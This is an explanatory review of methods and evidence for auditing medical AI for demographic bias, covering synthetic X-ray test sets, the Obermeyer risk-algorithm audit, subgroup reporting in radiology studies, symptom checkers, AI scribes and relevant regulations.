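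Even when overall accuracy is 94.9%, accuracy for a small group can be much lower. Moroianu and colleagues reported 98% race accuracy for RoentGen-v2, yet 37% of its prompts for Asian patients failed even after repeated attempts. An auditor who wants to use CompDiff's images of Asian patients needs to know the accuracy for that group.

Classifiers trained only on CompDiff's images had a slightly higher AUROC on real X-rays (0.796) than those trained only on RoentGen-v2's (0.785). When training continued on real images, the racial group with the worst results under RoentGen-v2 did better with CompDiff in 87.5% of comparisons, and the age group with the worst results did better in 71.9%.

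### Editing one feature of a real scan

A generator that edits real scans makes it possible to test a classifier on pairs of images, the original scan and its edited version. Suppose the generator adds fluid around the lungs to a normal X-ray, and the classifier's score for a hernia rises. The classifier may have learned a shortcut in which any sign of illness raises its score for every disease.

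*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) built an editor of this kind from the original RoentGen generator and a general image-editing method. A radiologist and a radiology resident reviewed 800 edited X-rays and judged 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight findings tested, the editor added the requested finding in 89% to 99% of cases. The review included no real X-rays for comparison, so the realism figure may be too high.

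Cooke and colleagues then added one finding at a time to normal X-rays and recorded how four diagnostic models scored the other findings. All four models' scores for those other findings changed, and most often rose. When the editor added a lung mass, even Ark+, the least affected model, ranked the edited scans 20 to 58 percentile points higher for other findings.

Some of these higher scores may be correct, because the editor often adds more than the user requests. It enlarged the heart in 92% of scans when adding pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), and in 35% to 50% when adding other findings. A model that reports an enlarged heart in such a scan is not using a shortcut. The test is more convincing for findings that the editor rarely adds unrequested. Zhou measured similar side effects in another X-ray editor. Changes that no reader can see might also affect a diagnostic model. Editing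 normal scans without adding disease would show how much the editing process alone changes the scores.

The choice of what to leave unchanged in an edited image is partly medical. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish three kinds of edit in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*. The first changes only the chosen feature, the second also changes whatever is statistically associated with it, and the third changes the feature and its effects but nothing else. Heart disease often causes pulmonary oedema, so an edit of the third kind that adds oedema would not enlarge the heart. RoentMod's edits are closer to the second kind. The same choice arises with demographics, such as whether making a patient older should also add the diseases of old age.

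Cooke and colleagues also used the edited scans for training, which removed most of the shortcuts and improved accuracy on outside data for five of six findings. But the retraining introduced a new bias. Because each edited scan had only one added finding, the model learned a spurious negative correlation between findings and tended to underestimate one when another was present.

### Testing a classifier on generated patients

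Researchers can also test a classifier on a whole set of generated patients. They request images with specific findings for each demographic group, run the classifier on them and compare its predictions with the requested findings. They then check the results by repeating the test on images of real patients.

Ji and colleagues tested a classifier trained on MIMIC-CXR on both real images and synthetic images from ChexGen. In both tests, the classifier did worst on women and on patients aged 66 and over. The real and synthetic results correlated at 0.995 across gender groups, 0.930 across age groups and 0.831 across combinations of gender, race and age.

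These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Two points always lie on a straight line, so a correlation between the results for only two groups is always 1 or −1. The CT study's correlation of 1.00 across the two sexes therefore shows only that the same sex scored higher in both tests. A value of 0.995 must include other differences, perhaps between diseases or performance measures, and it could be high because some diseases are easier to detect in both tests. A correlation also does not reveal constant error, since it would not change if every synthetic score were 10 points too high.

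The CompDiff study provides a better test because it reports the size of the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues retrained the generators on 31,694 images and set aside 28,174 real images that neither the generators nor the classifier had seen. They used this large set to estimate the classifier's AUROC in 27 intersections. Then they measured how far the estimates from synthetic images, and from a smaller real test set, were from those values:

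| Average error in AUROC | CompDiff images | FairDiffusion images | Small real test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 rarest intersections | 0.023 | 0.030 | 0.074 |
| 9 most common intersections | 0.038 | not stated | 0.010 |

In the rarest intersections, which had 6 to 47 images each in the small real test set, synthetic images gave much more accurate estimates than real ones. For Asian women aged 60 to 80, the small real set overstated AUROC by almost 0.10, while CompDiff's images gave an estimate within 0.01 of the large set's. In the most common intersections, the real test set was clearly more accurate. FairDiffusion was the most accurate generator in the nine intersections in between.

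The ranking of the generators is uncertain. Even the large real set had intervals of about ±0.05 in the rarest intersections, wider than the differences between generators. The study also tested only one classifier.

The CT study found a similar pattern with five classifiers. In subgroups with fewer than 1,500 images in the small real test set, the average error in the Matthews coefficient was 0.081 with synthetic images and 0.183 with real ones. In larger subgroups, the error was 0.178 with synthetic images and 0.070 with real ones. The seven subgroups that could be compared also ranked in the same order on the synthetic images as on the large real set.

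### Whether a biased generator makes a biased test

One objection to these audits is that they are circular. If a generator reproduces the gaps in its training data, a classifier trained on similar data may pass a test on synthetic patients that it would fail on real ones.

The agreement with real data partly answers this, and simple arithmetic shows how far. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of the diseased patients in some group, and a biased generator's images give a figure that is 5 percentage points off, however many images it produces. With n real patients, the typical error from chance is

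√(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

The chance error is 12.6 points for 10 patients, 5 points for 64 and 1.3 points for 1,000. The biased generator gives a better estimate than real patients only when there are fewer than 64 of them. The CompDiff and CT studies both show this pattern, so their results are compatible with a biased generator, as long as the bias is smaller than the chance error in a very small real sample.

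Generating more images narrows the confidence interval but does not reduce this bias, so an estimate with a narrow interval can still have a large error. In the rarest intersections, CompDiff's intervals were about a third narrower than those from the small real test set.

Synthetic images can also reproduce a classifier's real-patient results on one measure but not on another. With CompDiff's images, the overall AUROC, averaged over eight findings, was within 0.010 of the figure for real patients, but the underdiagnosis rate was off by 9.7 percentage points. With the other two generators' images, it was off by more than 23 points. AUROC depends only on how a classifier ranks patients, while underdiagnosis depends on how many fall on the wrong side of a threshold. Hospitals should not rely on synthetic images to estimate how many sick patients a classifier will miss.

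Agreement can also fail for particular attributes. *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2025) tested three melanoma classifiers on real and synthetic photographs. Differences in performance between men and women were similar on the two sets, but the results by age did not fully agree. In the CT study, a separate classifier assigned only 33% to 37% of the synthetic images to the requested age group, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five groups. Either the generator rarely shows age correctly or that classifier cannot recognise it, and in both cases it is unclear why the subgroup rankings agreed so well.

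The comparison data in the CT study were not independent of the generator either. The researchers pooled the generator's training images with 24,969 others and drew the large real test set from that pool. About 72% of the pool had been used to train the generator. Synthetic images that resemble those patients would agree with the real results more closely than images from a generator trained on other patients. The CompDiff study avoided this problem by keeping its reference patients separate from the training data.

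Even the CompDiff audit only partly answers the objection. Its generators had seen a few patients from the rare intersections, and the researchers did not repeat the audit with the models trained without 16 intersections. Suppose a disease looks fainter in one group and the training data contain no examples of it in that group. A generator that composes images of such patients from what it learned about other groups may show the disease too clearly, and a classifier that misses the faint version would then pass the audit.

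That audit also used one hospital's data for the generators, the classifier and the reference patients. Software had extracted the disease labels from radiology reports, and if it made more mistakes for one group, those mistakes would affect both the synthetic and the real results, which could then agree and both be wrong. Checking the synthetic estimates against patients from another hospital, whose diagnoses were confirmed by something other than the original reports, would test for this.

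## Audits of medical AI in use and what developers report

Laboratory tests usually end with the model's answer, but in a hospital a doctor may follow or ignore that answer, and the patient then gets better or worse. To study bias in hospital use, an auditor needs the system's inputs, its outputs and the patients' later outcomes. Outside researchers rarely get all three. The best-known audit that had them examined a system that predicts risk, not a generative model, but it shows what auditors can learn with this access.

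### An audit with inputs, outputs and outcomes

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that helps American health systems choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. The algorithm calculates each patient's risk score from a year of insurance claims. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th.

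The researchers had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. With fewer records, they could have reached the opposite conclusion:

| Records available | Finding | What an auditor might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Average percentile of 52 for Black patients and 50 for White patients | No sign of bias against Black patients |
| Scores and later costs | At the median score, costs of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients | Predictions are about right for both groups |
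| Scores and later health | At the 97th percentile, 4.8 chronic conditions for Black patients and 3.8 for White patients | Black patients must be sicker to get the same score |
| All of these and the training label | The algorithm predicts cost, and equally ill Black patients cost $1,801 less a year | Using cost to stand for illness causes the bias |

The cost records were accurate, but Black patients received less care for the same illnesses, so their lower spending did not mean they were healthier. The developer had left race out of the inputs, but this did not prevent the bias because the fault was in the label.

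To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same kind of data to predict different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The paper's better-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it. The simulation used the patients' actual later health, which isn't available when an algorithm makes its prediction, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

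The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

A generative model could have the same fault. If a developer trained a language model to recommend extra care from past spending or referrals, the model might give a patient the same inadequate recommendation whatever race was stated. A paired test that changed only the stated race would then find nothing, but comparing the model's recommendations with patients' later health would reveal the problem.

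### What radiology studies report

Published validation studies could give outsiders some of this information without access to a hospital's records. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) checked how often such studies provide it. The team, at Osaka Metropolitan University, collected 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products from 142 manufacturers.

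| Attribute | Studies giving patient numbers by group | Studies also giving results by group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 | 59 |
| Age | 79 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 8 |
| Any of these | 392 | 77 |

Only 14% of the studies therefore gave both patient numbers and results for any subgroup. Those 77 studies covered 52 products, which leaves 200 products without a single such study. (The university's press release, *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026), implies that all 545 studies reported demographic data, but the paper puts the number at 392.)

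More recent studies were somewhat more likely to describe their patients, but not significantly more likely to report results by group. Manufacturer sponsorship made no detectable difference either. The search ended in November 2024, so the review cannot show whether reporting has improved since.

Walston and colleagues calculate how much an overall figure could hide. If S is a product's overall sensitivity and x is a group's share of the patients, the lowest possible sensitivity for that group is

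minimum = 1 − (1 − S) / x

One widely studied chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients. Out of 100 patients with a disease, the product would miss 16. If all 16 were among the 47 women, its sensitivity would be 66% for women and 100% for men. If a group made up 14% of patients, the product could miss every case in that group and still have an overall sensitivity of 84%.

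These are worst cases, not estimates of actual performance. The formula should use the group's share of the patients with the disease, but the paper uses its share of all patients. If women made up only 30% of the patients with the disease, the minimum would fall from 66% to 47%.

Publishing subgroup results would not be enough if the groups were too small. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, a study needs about 139 diseased patients in each group. At a prevalence of 10%, it would need roughly 1,400 men and 1,400 women. By a similar calculation, 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets were probably too small to compare the sexes.

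The review covers only radiology, and one researcher carried out the search. When subgroup results are missing, readers cannot tell whether a product is biased.

Regulators' public documents contain similar gaps. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no results by age, sex or ethnicity for any of the 20 products approved in Japan that it covered. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* examined 692 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the approvals reported race or ethnicity, and 9.0% included a prospective study of the device after it went on sale.

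### Heart-attack advice from symptom checkers

Anyone can test a consumer product through its public website. Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026), in *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, did so in March 2026 with Ada Health, Isabel Healthcare and Docus AI. Of these, the paper describes only Docus as producing its answers with a generative language model. The researchers entered four invented cases, each once as a man and once as a woman in their forties:

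| Place of heart attack in the results, man / woman | Isabel | Ada | Docus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack with chest pressure | 1st / 3rd | 1st / 1st | high / high probability |
| Heart attack without chest pressure | 3rd / 1st | 3rd / 5th | high / moderate probability |
| Panic attack | 5th / 7th | outside the top four for both | 2nd / 3rd |

(For Docus, the category was acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks.)

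Not all the differences disadvantaged the woman. Isabel ranked heart attack higher for the man when there was chest pressure and higher for the woman when there was not. In the fourth case, a blood clot in the lung, Ada ranked heart attack first for the woman and third for the man.

For the heart attack without chest pressure, Docus gave the woman a lower probability than the man, even though her results described such symptoms as occurring "especially in women". His results described them as occurring "especially in males", so at least one of the explanations is wrong. Docus also described immediate medical attention as "crucial" for him, but prompt evaluation as "important" for her.

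Khan and Paasche-Orlow ran each version only once and always tested the man first, so random variation or the order of testing could explain some of the differences. They describe their findings as a source of hypotheses, not proof of systematic bias.

It is also unclear which differences would be medically justified. Women with heart attacks are more likely than men to have no chest pressure, but this does not show how strongly chest pressure predicts a heart attack in each sex. Khan and Paasche-Orlow consider the evidence on that mixed. They argue that advice to seek urgent care should depend on a person's absolute risk, not on whether the condition is more common in the other sex.

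Results also vary because real users choose their own words. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) describes a study in which participants often gave chatbots too little information for a diagnosis, and slight changes in wording often led to dramatically different advice. If men and women tend to describe the same illness differently, a product could serve one sex worse even if it gave identical answers to identical text. A paired test would not detect this. There is also no evidence yet, following the symptom-checker audit, on what real users did with the advice.

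### AI note-taking across accents and languages

An ambient scribe records a conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the clinical note. Speech recognition software transcribes the recording, and a language model writes the note from the transcript, so a transcription mistake can end up in the patient's record.

*Beyond Time Saved*, a commentary on AI scribes for nurses, describes a test of four speech recognition systems on recordings of home-care visits in the United States. All four were significantly less accurate for Black patients than for White patients. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* cites research by Koenecke and colleagues that found error rates twice as high for Black speakers as for White speakers.

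These results concern transcripts, and a language model may correct some errors or leave them out of the note. In a simulation by Anderson and colleagues, transcripts contained an average of 13.9 errors, of which 19.5% reached the note, or about 2.7 per note. If one group's transcripts had twice as many errors and the same share reached the notes, each note would contain about 5.4 on average. Researchers would have to measure whether that share is the same for every group.

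AI scribes can also copy an interpreter's mistakes into the notes of a medical visit. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) had medical students act out five visits in Spanish and English, with 20 deliberate mistakes by the interpreter. Two commercial scribes were tested on the recordings. One included 11 of the mistakes in its notes and the other included 12.

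Most of the mistakes that the scribes repeated were in the interpretation of what the patient said. One scribe repeated 8 of these 10 mistakes and the other repeated all 10. Of the 10 mistakes in interpreting the doctor, they repeated 3 and 2, respectively. In one visit, the interpreter left out the patient's report of not hearing well, and one scribe's note then stated that the patient had no other hearing problems. In another visit, the interpreter dropped "black stools", a possible sign of internal bleeding, from the doctor's question. Both scribes' notes recorded that the patient had denied having them.

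The scribes had access to the original Spanish, and one sometimes used it to recover details the interpreter had omitted, such as a child's wheezing. An English-speaking doctor taking notes by hand could not have done that. The study had no such doctor for comparison, so it does not show whether scribes make interpreted visits more or less safe. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 20 mistakes. The 95% interval for 12 out of 20 is about 36% to 81%.

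Separate audits of different patient groups cannot reliably show whether a tool serves one group worse, because auditors count errors differently. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes and found a verified failure in 28% to 97% of sampled notes, depending on the standard applied. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors counted, compared with 54% to 86% in other published audits. If one audit covered Spanish speakers and another covered English speakers, a large difference between them could come entirely from how the auditors counted, so a fair comparison needs the same method for both groups.

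According to a separate framework paper, also titled *Beyond Time Saved*, most published evaluations have mainly covered English-speaking patients in straightforward visits. In Singapore, patients, relatives and doctors may switch between several languages in one conversation. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) argues for collecting recordings of real multilingual consultations, because scripted ones cannot show how often such problems arise.

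### What clinicians do with biased output

Developers often present clinician review as the safeguard against an AI scribe's mistakes. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested part of this assumption in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* by comparing 66,297 sections of AI-drafted notes with the versions that clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, signed between late 2023 and mid-2025. A program searched both versions for 251 terms that may stigmatise patients.

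At least one such term appeared in 21.4% of the drafts, rising to 24.0% of the final sections after clinicians reviewed them. Clinicians removed a term from only 23.2% of the drafts that contained one, and they added terms such as "poor historian" and "unreliable" to 7.8% of the drafts that had none.

However, many of the terms are harmless in context. "Control" alone accounts for about 35% of the matches in the drafts, and it is hard to avoid in a note on diabetes. "Failure" may be part of "heart failure". Clinicians who left these words in place were not necessarily accepting biased language. Zhou and colleagues also excluded about a third of the original sections because the final text was empty. If clinicians deleted some of those drafts because of their wording, the study missed the most thorough corrections.

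The results pool all patients, so they do not show whether the terms appeared more often in the notes of Black patients or women. The researchers also did not compare the drafts with the conversations, so a word such as "angry" may have come from the patient, the doctor's description or the scribe itself. To tell whether scribes amplify the bias in clinical language, an auditor would need the recordings, the patients' demographics and notes that clinicians wrote without AI.

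The audit of the care-management algorithm provides evidence on decisions. Doctors saw the risk scores along with other information about each patient, and could have favoured patients who were sicker than their scores suggested:

| Way of choosing patients | Black patients among those enrolled |
|---|---|
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Actual enrolment, largely by doctors | 19.2% |
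| Those with the worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. This may overstate the correction, since the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% was not significant in the paper's own test (P = 0.83). Administrative rules also affected who could enrol, so the figures do not measure doctors' judgement alone.

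Neither study randomly assigned clinicians to see biased or unbiased output, so they cannot show how much the output changed clinicians' decisions. But both suggest that a clinician's signature is weak evidence that someone has removed a bias.

### What the rules require

Walston and colleagues point out that FDA clearance or a European CE mark indicates that a product performs appropriately for its intended use, not that it is safe and unbiased for each demographic group. Companies also do not have to publish their submitted evidence in a peer-reviewed journal.

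Four newer texts deal with bias more directly. The descriptions below give their content when they were issued in 2024 and 2025, and later amendments or delays may have changed which duties apply:

| Text | Whom it addresses | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| US non-discrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act (2024) | Hospitals and other providers that receive federal health funding | Reasonable efforts to find decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination |
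| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices (2025) | Device manufacturers | Performance results for relevant subgroups, as a non-binding recommendation |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Mainly developers of high-risk systems, including many medical devices | Sufficiently representative data, checks for possible biases, and documentation |
| STANDING Together recommendations (published in 2024) | People who create or use health datasets | Voluntary reporting of who is in a dataset and of its known limitations |

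None of these rules gives an independent auditor a general right to a system's inputs, outputs and patient outcomes. The American rule places the duty on hospitals, which may not know how a vendor trained its product. It would cover the care-management algorithm because it used age and sex, but a hospital that searched the algorithm's inputs for race would have found nothing. The European law requires developers to keep detailed records, but mainly for regulators. AI scribes sold as administrative software may fall outside the rules for medical devices.

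Walston and colleagues describe a circular problem in which regulators lack the data to write rules on subgroup bias, and companies publish little data because no rule requires it. They recommend that studies report patient numbers and results by group in a standard format. If a hospital's records lack demographic details, researchers could also test the product on a shared dataset that has them.

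Hospitals can do some of this work without waiting for developers. The Irvine clinics already had the AI drafts and the signed notes, and the care-management audit relied on one hospital's records. If a hospital also kept the product's version number, a sample of recordings made with patients' consent, and each patient's language and demographic details, it could compare error rates between groups and track patients' outcomes.
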